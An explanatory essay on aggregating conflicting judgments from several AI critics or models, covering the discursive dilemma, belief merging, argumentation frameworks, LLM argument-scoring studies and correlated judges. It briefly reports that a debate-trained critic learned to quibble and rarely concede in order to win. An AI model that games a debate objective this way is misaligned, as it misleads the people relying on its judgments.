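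With a single prompt, models usually removed far too many claims. Sonnet 4.5 removed more than a third of the sound claims in VitaminC, and QXR reduced that to about 4%. Asking the model to reason step by step or showing it examples did not solve the problem. But QXR did slightly worse than the single prompt for Opus 4.6 on FEVER, where the conflicts were simpler. On RAMDocs, QXR lowered precision for three of the five models, meaning that a larger share of the claims they kept should have been removed.

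Models judge small groups of claims more reliably than large ones, so larger sets are harder to join safely. In the worst case, each claim links one fact to the next in a long chain, and changing any link changes whether the whole chain is consistent. QXR asks many of its questions about smaller groups, but step 1 always checks all the remaining claims together. If the model misses a conflict in that step, the program stops and the conflict remains. He and colleagues did not test sets of hundreds of claims, so it is unclear how quickly these errors increase as sets grow.

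The scores also do not measure whether QXR keeps the true claims. Each contradiction in VitaminC consists of two opposing claims, and removing either one counts as a correct repair. Because QXR treated each set as a whole, it found one conflict at a time. Removing any claim in the conflict would resolve it, so QXR used a fixed tie-breaking rule to choose which one to remove. He and colleagues warn that consistent claims are not necessarily true and that automatic removal may suppress valid minority evidence.

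For a panel, the repair can create a new false conjunction. Suppose the system pools B's and C's claims without their names: p, not-p, q, not-q, not-r, and the rule linking r to p and q. It has to remove at least two, and the three ways to remove only two leave B's position, C's position, or "not-p and not-q". The third means that both safeguards work, although each critic thinks one of them has failed. Entering whole positions would prevent this, but the repair would then have to discard one critic's position entirely. A safer use of QXR is to run only the search and list the conflicts it finds, keeping every claim under its speaker's name.

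### Is the largest consistent set the likeliest to be true?

Under fairly strong assumptions, the most likely state of affairs is the one that agrees with the most recorded claims, and those claims form the largest consistent set. Suppose each claim is right with probability 0.8, errors are independent, and all possible states of affairs were equally likely beforehand. If one state of affairs makes one more claim true than another does, the record is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely under the first.

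For the three critics of the patch, this gives a tie. Each critic makes three claims, about p, q and r. If A is right, five of the nine claims are true, and the same holds for B and C. Running B a second time breaks the tie, because B's position then agrees with eight of the twelve claims, while A's and C's each agree with six. But a second run of the same model may repeat the first run's mistake. Splitting one objection into several smaller ones would give a critic a similar advantage.

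Counting whole positions avoids the second problem but not the first, and it can let a very small group prevail. Batens points out that if two participants are compatible and 98 others are each incompatible with everyone else, the pair forms the largest consistent group and determines the outcome.

Speakers also differ in reliability. If one critic is right 95% of the time, its support for a claim multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 19. Three independent critics who are each right 70% of the time together multiply the odds by only about 12.7, so the single critic should prevail over three of them, though a fourth would tip the balance the other way. He et al. suggest a version of QXR that sets a higher penalty for removing reliable claims, which would account for these differences if somebody could measure each speaker's reliability.

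The largest set may well contain an error, even if it is the most likely candidate. Thirty independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true have only a 21% chance of all being true.

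## Why can voting claim by claim give an inconsistent verdict?

A panel can also decide each claim separately by majority vote, but for the three critics of the patch, this produces a contradiction. A and B accept p (an attacker can control the input), A and C accept q (the length check can be bypassed), and B and C reject r (the patch is exploitable). The panel therefore accepts p and q but rejects r, even though the critics agree that r holds exactly when p and q both do. This happens because only A accepts both p and q.

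Kornhauser and Sager give a legal example of this problem. Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it, and they vote in the same pattern as A, B and C. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, distinguishes two descriptions of the problem. In the *doctrinal paradox*, voting on the two issues and voting directly on the case lead to opposite rulings. In the *discursive dilemma*, the philosopher Philip Pettit's generalisation, the majority verdicts on all the questions contradict one another.

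The speakers can vote at different times. Mongin imagines a fourth judge who has to make sense of three earlier rulings, much like a system that collects reviews from separate runs. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide.

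With more conditions, voting claim by claim can even contradict a unanimous opinion. Suppose an exploit also requires the program to run with administrator rights, and each of three critics denies a different one of the three conditions. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so together the votes imply that the patch is exploitable, although every critic thinks it is safe. List and Pettit describe the same pattern among employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device.

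### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem affects many voting rules besides simple majority. They assume that each speaker's position has three properties. It is *complete*, meaning that it includes either the claim or its negation for every claim on the list. It is *consistent*, so it never includes both. And it is *deductively closed*, so it includes every listed claim that follows from the others in it. They then look for a rule whose verdict always has these properties too, and which meets three conditions:

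- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of such positions.
- *Anonymity*: the verdict stays the same if speakers swap positions.
- *Systematicity*: the verdict on a claim depends only on which speakers accept that claim, and it depends on them in the same way for every claim.

If there are at least two speakers and the list contains p, q, "p and q" and its negation, no such rule exists. The critics' positions show why:

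1. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters. Claims with equal support must therefore receive the same verdict.
2. Two critics accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". The panel must accept all three claims or none of them.
3. If it accepts all three, p and q imply "p and q", which contradicts the third claim.
4. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "p and q", because it has rejected the negation. But "p and q" implies p, which it has also rejected.

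For a larger odd panel, one can add pairs of critics, one accepting both p and q and the other rejecting both. For an even panel, one can arrange a tie on "p and q", giving the claim and its negation equal support. The proof does not depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a two-thirds or unanimity rule.

Mongin calls systematicity questionable, and it seems reasonable to demand more votes for some claims than for others. Several later theorems therefore assume only *independence*, which means that the verdict on a claim depends only on the votes on that claim, but the threshold can vary between claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List showed in 2007 that when the claims are closely connected, an independent rule that also respects unanimous votes must be a *dictatorship*, which always copies the same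 speaker.

The encyclopedia gives the court's questions as an example, but they allow an exception. A panel could accept each of p, q and r only if every critic does, and otherwise assert its negation. This rule treats all critics alike, respects unanimity and is always consistent, because every critic accepts r exactly when every critic accepts both p and q. With A, B and C, however, it returns not-p, not-q and not-r, so the panel asserts that both safeguards work, which none of the critics believes.

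### What each way out gives up

Every consistent procedure must therefore drop at least one of the theorem's requirements. The main options give very different verdicts on the patch:

| Procedure | Requirement it gives up | Verdict on the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Vote only if the speakers' views line up | universal domain | none, because these views do not line up |
| Let one critic decide | anonymity | that critic's position |
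| Vote on p and q, then derive r | systematicity | exploitable |
| Vote on r alone | systematicity and completeness | not exploitable, with no finding on p or q |
| Require more than two thirds for each claim | completeness | no finding on p, q or r |
| Report the majorities without drawing conclusions | deductive closure | p, q and not-r |
| Report the majorities and everything they imply | consistency | both exploitable and not exploitable |

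Views "line up" if the speakers can be arranged from left to right so that, for every claim, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that this restriction avoids the paradox. With an odd number of speakers, the one in the middle agrees with the majority on every claim, so the verdict is that speaker's position. No arrangement works for A, B and C. Putting A in the middle works for p and q but fails for r, which only A accepts. Putting B in the middle fails for q, which only B rejects, and putting C in the middle fails for p, which only C rejects. Discussion might make the critics' views line up, but models in discussion also converge on wrong answers.

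Voting on the premises first works only if people agree which claims are the premises. A panel could instead vote on p and r and derive q. It would then accept p, reject r and conclude that the length check works, which is B's position. Starting with q and r gives C's position, and starting with p and q gives A's. Whoever sets the order therefore decides which critic prevails. Premise voting also gives critics a reason to misreport their views. B thinks the patch is safe but accepts p. If B voted against p as well as q, p would lose by two votes to one, and the panel would call the patch safe.

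A high threshold is much safer. Suppose the list has k claims and the panel accepts a claim only if more than (k − 1)/k of the speakers do. Then fewer than 1/k of the speakers reject any accepted claim. Even if each accepted claim has different dissenters, together they make up less than the whole panel, so at least one speaker holds everything the panel accepts. This rules out contradictions as well as conjunctions that nobody supports. But with 30 claims, a panel of up to 30 speakers would need unanimity on each one. The patch panel would have nothing to report unless somebody added to the list "p or q", which all three critics accept.

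List and Pettit consider the last two options in the table unattractive because a group could hardly act on such verdicts. Reporting the majorities without drawing conclusions is still useful as a record of the votes, if readers see the counts and do not mistake the three results for a joint finding.

### Does a weaker logic remove the problem?

The majority verdict fails because p, q and "not both p and q" conflict as a group, although any two of them are compatible. Porello's *Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics* uses a theorem by Nehring and Puppe that majority voting is always consistent if and only if every minimal conflict among the listed claims involves at most two of them. Two contradictory claims can't both win a majority, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to hold both claims.

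Porello tests the three claims in weaker logics. They still conflict in intuitionistic logic, which rejects "p or not-p" as a general law, and in the full versions of linear and relevant logic, but not in *additive linear logic*. Linear logic drops *weakening*, the rule that an inference stays valid when premises are added, and its "and" then splits into two connectives. The multiplicative "and" can join conclusions from different sets of premises. The additive "and" requires the same premises to support both conclusions, so p and q entered as separate premises do not yield "p and q".

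In the additive part of the logic, every conflict involves exactly two claims, so majority voting cannot produce a conflict. The same is true of the additive part of relevant logic. The speakers can still reason classically, as long as the system uses the weaker logic to assess the panel's verdict.

But the panel still accepts p and q and rejects r, so an engineer who applies ordinary logic to this verdict will find the contradiction again. As in discussive logic, the system stays consistent by not combining separate claims to draw conclusions.

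Replacing plain claims with hedged ones does not always make them easier to combine, even though "p may be true" is compatible with "p may be false". *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, May 2026) proves that dictatorship can be unavoidable even if every claim is about what is necessarily so. One of its models has six worlds in a ring, numbered 0 to 5. "Necessarily p" means that p holds in worlds 0 and 1. Adding a second "necessarily" changes the pair to worlds 1 and 2, and adding a third changes it to worlds 2 and 3.

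Anyone who accepts the claims about worlds 0 and 1 and about worlds 2 and 3 must also accept the claim about worlds 1 and 2. Suppose one speaker accepts all three claims, another accepts only the claim about 0 and 1, and a third accepts only the claim about 2 and 3. Majorities then accept the claims about 0 and 1 and about 2 and 3 but reject the claim about 1 and 2, just as majorities of the critics accept p and q but reject r.

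For this family of models, Nagai and Ono show that any rule that respects unanimity and treats each claim and its negation symmetrically must be a dictatorship. The symmetry condition excludes the rule of accepting a claim only when everybody does. The theorem does not cover every set of hedged claims, but it does show that hedging alone doesn't guarantee a consistent verdict. Voting in a fixed order is still possible, and Nagai and Ono give an efficient way to do it in these models.

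### Merging positions by distance

*Belief merging*, which computer scientists developed for conflicting databases and sensors, chooses between whole states of affairs instead of voting on claims. In the standard framework, by Konieczny and Pino Pérez, a common version works as follows:

1. List every state of affairs that the agreed rule allows.
2. Count the simple claims on which each state differs from each speaker's position. This count is the *Hamming distance*.
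3. Add up the distances and keep the state or states with the smallest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this method to the court case. In the table below, critics replace the judges. The last column uses a different distance, explained after the table.

| State | From A | From B | From C | Hamming total | Total in coherent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r (A's position) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
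| p, not-q, not-r (B's position) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| not-p, q, not-r (C's position) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| not-p, not-q, not-r | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The majority's verdict of p, q and not-r would have a total of only 3, but the agreed rule excludes it. The critics' own positions tie at 4. If the system keeps the tie, it can assert only what is true in all three positions. It can therefore say that p or q holds, which all the critics accept, but it leaves r open. The method avoids the impossibility theorem by giving up independence, and with it systematicity, so whether it accepts p can depend on the votes on q and r.

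The three-way tie depends on using the Hamming distance, which Duddy and Piggins argue counts some disagreements twice. A and B disagree about r only because they disagree about q, yet the distance between them is 2. Duddy and Piggins instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one position into the other. Changing A's view of q also changes its view of r, so A and B are one step apart. B and C are two steps apart because they disagree about both p and q. A's position then has the smallest total distance, so the merged verdict is that the patch is exploitable.

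Merging can also produce a conjunction that no source supports. The encyclopedia describes two financial experts, one of whom expects four shares all to rise while the other expects them all to fall. A version of merging that spreads the disagreement as evenly as possible selects the six states in which two shares rise and two fall. The merged verdict is then that exactly two shares will rise, which both experts deny. Minimising the total distance from the two forecasts avoids this, but only because all 16 possible states have the same total, so none is ruled out.

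Merging conjoins positions when they are compatible, so it protects no better against the phantom exploit than reasoning from maximal consistent subsets does. It does have the advantage that a speaker gains nothing by splitting "p and q" into two claims, because the distance depends on what a position means, not on how it is divided.

### Merging before a language model writes

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried belief merging as a remedy for summaries that smooth over disagreement. They tested it on 914 films from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, with about 94 short reviews per film. Their pipeline has three stages:

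1. A language model reads each review and records whether it is positive or negative about seven aspects of the film, including the plot, pacing and performances.
2. A merging program finds the set of ratings with the smallest total distance from the reviews. If several sets tie, it averages them.
3. A language model turns each merged rating into a sentence, then combines the sentences into a short summary.

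For comparison, the researchers gave models all the reviews and had them merge the reviews while writing the summaries. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10. In the table, "contrast" measures how clearly a summary shows disagreement between reviewers, and "groundedness" measures how well the reviews support the summary.

| Model that writes the summary | Contrast, merging while writing | Contrast, merging first | Groundedness, merging while writing | Groundedness, merging first |
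|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 2.16 | 7.94 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 4.96 | 8.31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 8.19 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 8.73 | 8.20 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 8.11 | 8.52 |

Merging first greatly helped the two LLaMA models, but some of that gain came from getting them to do the task at all. For one film, both had responded to the raw reviews with program code instead of a summary. The Qwen models' results changed little. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, showed disagreement less clearly with merging first.

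The likely reason is that merging discards the disagreement before the model starts to write. The third-stage prompt describes each merged rating only as positive or negative. If 60 critics liked a film's plot and 34 disliked it, the model would receive only a positive rating for the plot. It could contrast the good plot with poor pacing, but could not report that critics were divided about the plot. GPT-4.1 may have given some credit for contrasts between different aspects of a film. The researchers inspected summaries of 50 films themselves, and their impressions matched the scores, though they had chosen films on which the scores diverged.

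The study is also a weak test of whether merging solves the discursive dilemma. Unless some rule connects the seven aspects, minimising the total distance gives the same result as a majority vote on each aspect, and no contradiction can arise. Moreover, the reviews express opinions about films, which can be summarised fairly without deciding who is right, but whether a length check works is a question of fact.

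### Which verdict is more likely to be true?

Suppose each critic has an 80% chance of being right about p and an 80% chance of being right about q, all six judgements are independent, and each critic works out r from its own answers. The chance that the panel is right about r then depends on the state of the patch:

| True state | Vote on p and q, then derive r | Vote on r |
|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards fail, so the patch is exploitable | 80.3% | 70.5% |
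| One safeguard fails | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Neither safeguard fails | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Voting on the premises catches more exploitable patches, while voting on r clears more safe ones. Critics can be right about r by luck. If only the length check fails, a critic who thinks only the input path is unsafe is wrong about both premises but still correctly calls the patch safe.

Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, compared the two procedures using Condorcet's jury theorem on the reliability of majorities. Voting on the premises is clearly better if the aim is to reach the truth without any mistakes along the way. If only the final answer matters, voting on the premises is still usually better, but a vote on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable. In the patch example, if the three kinds of safe patch are equally common, voting on r makes fewer mistakes overall when less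 than about 16% of patches are exploitable. Even then, voting on r may be the wrong choice for a security team, since missing an exploit usually does more harm than delaying a safe patch.

A two-to-one vote multiplies the odds in favour of a claim by 4. If p and q were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true before the vote, each now has an 80% chance, and the chance that both are true is 64%. The patch is therefore probably exploitable, even though two of the three critics say it is not. If p and q each had only a 30% chance before the vote, the chance that both are true is now about 40%.

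This calculation ignores the votes on r because they add no information if the critics derived r from p and q. The Hamming distance gives a tie because it treats those votes as further evidence, a duplication that counting coherent changes removes. But if B and C had each tried and failed to build a working exploit, their votes on r would be separate evidence, and it would be a mistake to ignore them. A system that combines reviews should therefore record whether each critic tested the conclusion or only inferred it.

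Jon Williamson goes further and proposes merging the evidence behind the judgements instead of the judgements themselves. The decision is then based on how probable each claim is given the combined evidence and how bad each possible error would be. For the patch, this would mean combining B's trace of the input path with C's test of the length check. If releasing an exploitable patch is ten times as bad as delaying a safe one, the team should hold the patch whenever the chance of an exploit is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The 64% and 40% estimates are both far above that, so the team can hold the patch without first settling which critic is right.

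## Can the conflict be settled by working out which arguments defeat which?

Voting and belief merging work from the speakers' conclusions, but critics and debaters also give reasons, and other speakers can object to those reasons. A system can record the objections and calculate which arguments survive them. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the standard way to do this. An *argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument *attacks* which. It omits everything else, including the arguments' content.

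Dung took the guiding principle from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." In one example, two people whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for refusing to recognise the first's. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then calls the second's government a terrorist one, which would justify not recognising it. This last argument attacks the reply. Because nothing attacks the last argument, it succeeds even if it is false, and the original complaint stands again. This is called *reinstatement*.

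### Which arguments survive

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another. It *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A set that is conflict-free and defends all its members is *admissible*.

Dung uses these definitions to describe two attitudes to a dispute. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not part of any larger one, so it represents a stance that somebody could hold against every recorded objection. A dispute may have several. The *grounded extension* is more cautious, and there is always exactly one, though it may be empty. For a finite set of arguments, one finds it as follows:

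1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Accept any argument whose attackers all face an attack from an accepted argument.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

### The patch before and after a test

Critic B argues that an attacker can control the input (p) but the length check works (not-q), and critic C argues the opposite on both points. If the system treats each critic's case as one argument, the two attack each other. Because both are attacked, step 1 accepts neither, and the grounded extension is empty. Each case defends itself by attacking its only attacker, so there are two preferred extensions, one for each critic.

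Suppose an engineer sends a packet from an outside machine and the packet reaches the patched code. This test result attacks C's case, and nothing attacks the test result. Step 1 accepts the test result, and step 2 then accepts B's case, because the test result has defeated C's case, the only argument attacking B's.

That goes too far. B's case includes the claim that the length check works, which the test did not examine. C's objection to the check has disappeared only because it was in the same argument as a mistaken claim about the input. Splitting each case in two fixes this:

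| Argument | Attacked by, before the test | Status after the test |
|---|---|---|
| B: outsiders can send input (p) | C's argument for not-p | accepted |
| C: only trusted software sends input (not-p) | B's argument for p | defeated |
| B: the length check works (not-q) | C's argument for q | undecided |
| C: the length check is flawed (q) | B's argument for not-q | undecided |

The system can now report that an attacker controls the input and that the dispute over the length check remains open. But before the test, the split arguments have four preferred extensions instead of two, one for each maximal consistent subset of the critics' claims, including the subset that contains p and q. Splitting is therefore safe if the system adopts the grounded extension, but it can create a false conjunction if the system adopts a preferred one.

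The grounded extension is safe partly because it accepts so little. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, count a conclusion as justified if every extension contains an argument for it. If we apply their definition to the two preferred extensions of the whole cases, we keep the conclusions that B and C share, that at least one safeguard has failed and that the patch is safe, whereas the grounded extension contains neither.

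### Conflicts missing from the list

Conflict-freeness prevents two arguments from being accepted together only if the system has recorded an attack between them. In the phantom exploit, only B's and C's warnings are on the list, and neither attacks the other. The grounded extension therefore contains both, so the patch again looks exploitable.

Even a program that finds attacks by fixed rules can miss a contradiction. In an example from Caminada and Amgoud, one piece of evidence suggests that John is married and another that he is a bachelor. The program includes the rules that married men have wives and bachelors do not, so it derives "John has a wife" and "John has no wife". These two conclusions attack each other, but the program finds no attack on the arguments for "married" or "bachelor", so it accepts both.

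Caminada and Amgoud therefore require that the accepted conclusions remain consistent after adding everything that follows from them by strict rules, which have no exceptions. One way to ensure this is to add the contrapositive of each strict rule. For example, the rule that bachelors have no wives gives the rule that a man with a wife is not a bachelor, and this new rule creates the missing attack.

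They also require the accepted conclusions to include everything that follows from them by strict rules. This is a problem for a panel because it brings back adjunction. Under the critics' agreed rule, a system that accepts p from B and q from C must also accept that the patch is exploitable (r).

Prakken's *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference* relaxes the closure requirement. As the lottery paradox suggests, the argument for r may be weaker than either argument it combines. Prakken therefore lets another argument defeat the combination without defeating either part, and requires closure only for inferences that rest on at most one fallible argument. If B's and C's arguments that the patch is safe are on record and the system ranks them above the combined argument for r, it can accept p and q separately and still reject r. If the system has lost those arguments,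 nothing attacks the combination and the phantom exploit remains.

### A prototype in which models attack one another's answers

A program can compute the grounded extension quickly, but it must be given the attacks. In *Rashomon Memory*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) had the speakers supply them. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to act as three advisers on a business client, one each for the relationship, legal risk and finances. Each adviser kept its own record of eight events, including a 15% discount. For each question, every adviser proposed an answer and could attack the others' proposals as misleading for that question. A program then computed the grounded extension.

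If one proposal survives, the system presents it as the answer, along with the objections that defeated the others. If several survive, it combines them. If none does, it reports the conflict. The four test questions produced all three outcomes:

| Question | Attacks | Surviving proposals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we offer the client's subsidiary similar terms? | 2 | risk, finance | combined |
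| Was the discount a good decision? | 0 | all three | combined |
| What is our current risk exposure? | 3 | risk | one selected |
| How should we prepare for the quarterly review? | 6 | none | conflict reported |

On the last question, each adviser attacked the other two, so the dispute had the same structure as the one between B and C before the test. The system presented all three recommendations and explained that the choice depended on the team's priorities.

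The discount question shows the risk of relying on recorded attacks. Sadowski and Chudziak use a very similar question, whether a contract renewal with the same client was a success, as an example of one that should end in a reported conflict. But no adviser attacked another on the discount question, so the system combined their assessments. If the assessments did conflict, the combined answer could have hidden the conflict.

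This is only a prototype, which Sadowski and Chudziak did not compare with a simpler system or test on users. They note that with three advisers, simple rules could produce the same outcomes. They prompted the advisers to attack only for a good reason and saw no indiscriminate attacks in the four questions, but speakers with something to gain may not be as restrained. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained to win debates learned to quibble and rarely concede, and in Dung's framework a single unanswered quibble is enough to defeat an argument.

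### Scoring arguments instead of accepting or rejecting them

In Dung's framework, a weak objection counts as much as a strong one. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that includes supporting arguments as well as attacks and gives each argument a score from 0 to 1. A language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, then scores both. A fixed formula calculates the claim's strength, and the system calls the claim true if its strength is above 0.5.

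The formula first combines the supporting arguments into one number S and the attacking arguments into another, A. For arguments with strengths v₁, …, vₙ, the combined value is

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ).

If the claim starts with a score of v₀, its final strength is

v₀ + (1 − v₀)(S − A) if S is larger, and v₀ − v₀(A − S) otherwise.

Suppose the claim that the length check can be bypassed starts at 0.5, C's argument for it scores 0.8 and B's argument against it scores 0.6. The claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the system accepts it. If B adds a second objection that also scores 0.6, the combined attack score A rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The claim then falls to 0.48 and the system rejects it, even if the second objection only rewords the first. In Dung's framework, adding a reworded copy with the same attackers and targets would not change which claims survive.

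Freedman and colleagues found that this method was about as accurate as asking a model to reason step by step. On medical claims, GPT-4o was 85% accurate with step-by-step reasoning. With the argument method, it was 83% accurate when it also set the claim's starting score, but 74% accurate when the claim started at a neutral 0.5. Much of the method's accuracy therefore came from the score the model gave the claim before any argument.

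Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MArgE*, extended the method to several speakers. Three small models each wrote up to three arguments for or against a claim, and GPT-4o mini scored them. The researchers then either calculated a verdict for each model and took a vote, or put all the arguments into one graph and calculated a single verdict. They used three sets of 500 claims, covering common misconceptions, questions that take several steps of reasoning, and medicine:

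| Method | Misconceptions | Several steps | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models vote directly | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| Separate graphs, then a vote | 68.3% | 66.1% | 56.8% |
| One shared graph | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| One shared graph, GPT-4o mini also rates the claim | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |

Pooling the arguments was 1.2 to 3.4 points more accurate than voting on the separate verdicts. Letting the stronger model rate the claim itself raised accuracy far more, and on medicine that model did better without the other models' arguments. The shared graph was also steadier than judge-decided debate. With one pair of models, debate accuracy on misconceptions ranged from 60.6% to 83.8% depending on which model took which role, while the shared graph scored 82.6%. Merging similarly worded arguments did not help, so repetition may have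 done little harm in these tests.

All these models are now old. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, used a recent one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of real debates and discussions. Examples include which side won over more of the audience and whether a petitioner won in the US Supreme Court. Freedman and colleagues' method got 65.7% right, compared with 74.4% when the model was asked directly. Han and colleagues got 78.4% by building arguments from the perspective of each speaker in the transcript, scoring each argument separately from its relevance to its target, and taking the starting score from a second model that specialises in choosing between fixed answers. However, the second model got 77.0% on its own.

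The calculation itself seems to have helped a little. When Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the same graph and scores and asked it for a verdict, it was right 75.1% of the time. But most of the benefit came when the second model was unsure. When that model was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones. These questions also concern who prevailed, so the results do not show how well the method identifies who was right.

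Han and colleagues also used grounded extensions to sort conflicting search results. In one example, a news headline described a hot pepper burning a hole in a man's oesophagus, but the article attributed the tear to vomiting. A model gave the article's text a credibility score of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline and defeated it. However, with ten search results per question, the grounded extension kept every result for 73% to 94% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Contradictory results with the same credibility also don't attack each other, so if nothing else attacks them, both enter the grounded extension, whereas mutual attacks would have kept both out.

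### When an attack is missing or invented

The main objection to these methods is that the verdict depends on getting the list of attacks right. Before the test, B's argument for p and C's argument for not-p should attack each other. An incomplete list changes the result completely:

| Attacks recorded | Arguments accepted | Verdict on p |
|---|---|---|
| both | neither | undecided |
| only B's on C's | B's | true |
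| only C's on B's | C's | false |
| none | both | both true and false |

Invented attacks can also change the verdict. After the test, a baseless objection that the engineer had tested an old version would defeat the test result and leave p undecided again. When arguments are scored, the verdict may depend on very small differences. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the system had to predict whether the side in favour of performance-enhancing drugs in sport had won a debate. Two rebuttals of opposing arguments raised the strength of that side's claim from 0.492 to 0.526, which changed the prediction from wrong to right.

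A system that works from a transcript, like the framework in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026), has to extract the attacks between arguments from the text, and models can get many of them wrong. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 models on 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays. The models had to decide whether the first statement supported the second, attacked it or did neither. The best method had an F1 score of 0.427 out of 1 for attacks. F1 combines the share of real attacks found with the share of reported attacks that were real. If those two shares were equal, the models missed more than half of the real attacks, and more than half of the attacks they reported were wrong. Only 42 pairs were real attacks, so the score is imprecise, and newer models may do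 better. Disagreement may also be easier to spot between critics than within one student's essay.

A second model can check the graph, but it makes mistakes too. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, deliberately damaged 112 graphs that people had drawn from short texts, for instance by adding a loop in which arguments support one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught each kind of damage at least 96% of the time when given three attempts. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs, and its verdict varied between identical requests for 6.2% of the 112. It repeatedly mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it.

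An ordinary program found all the damage in about a millisecond per graph, with no false alarms. Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose running such programs first, then checking whether the graph's main claim survives the attacks, a stage they have not yet built. Language models would handle only what remains, including the hardest question, which is whether each recorded attack matches what the speakers meant.

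Defenders of these methods reply that people can inspect the graph and correct it. A judge model that writes a verdict in prose also has to decide which objections succeed, and may get just as many wrong, but a reader can't easily find its mistakes. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the system wrongly rejected a claim because an argument against it scored 0.9. A user noticed that the argument was fallacious and lowered its score to 0.5, and the system then accepted the claim. Freedman and colleagues also prove that with their formula such corrections never push the verdict the wrong way. For example, raising the score of an argument for the claim can't weaken the claim.

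That guarantee concerns the direction of the change, so it applies equally to a user's mistaken corrections. Inspection also works much better for invented attacks than for missing ones, because an invented attack is written down, while finding a missing one means considering pairs of arguments that appear unrelated. Twenty arguments have 380 possible attacks, and few readers would check them all.

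A program could narrow the search by removing each recorded attack and adding each absent one, one at a time, and listing the changes that alter the verdict. In the split version of the patch, p stays accepted if the program removes either attack between B's and C's arguments about the input, but not if it removes the test's attack on C. An engineer should therefore confirm that the test packet came from outside before relying on p.

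## How much is agreement worth when the speakers share a model?

The vote calculations for the patch assumed that the critics make mistakes independently. But two critics that run on the same model may misread the same line of code for the same reason, and the second vote then adds much less than the first. Critics from different companies may also make the same mistakes, since their models learn from much the same text.

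### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical case for counting votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above 1/2, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With p = 0.7, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of nine 90.1%. If p is below 1/2, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows.

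The critics' verdicts must be independent given the truth. If the length check really is flawed, B missing the flaw must not make C more likely to miss it too. Good critics often agree because they are right, which doesn't violate this condition. The condition fails if both critics learned the same mistaken belief about a library function, or if the flaw is unusually hard to see.

### How many votes a panel is worth

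Survey statisticians have a similar problem, because nine neighbours tend to give more similar answers than nine strangers. Leslie Kish's 1965 book on sampling gives a formula for how much information such a group provides. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. If every judge's score has variance σ² and every pair of judges has correlation φ, the average of k scores has variance

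σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

The average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli tested nine models whose correlation φ averaged 0.391 on the main dataset, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Three critics with the same correlation would be worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68. At this correlation, no panel can be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.56 votes, so adding any number of similar judges to the nine would contribute less than 0.4 of a vote.

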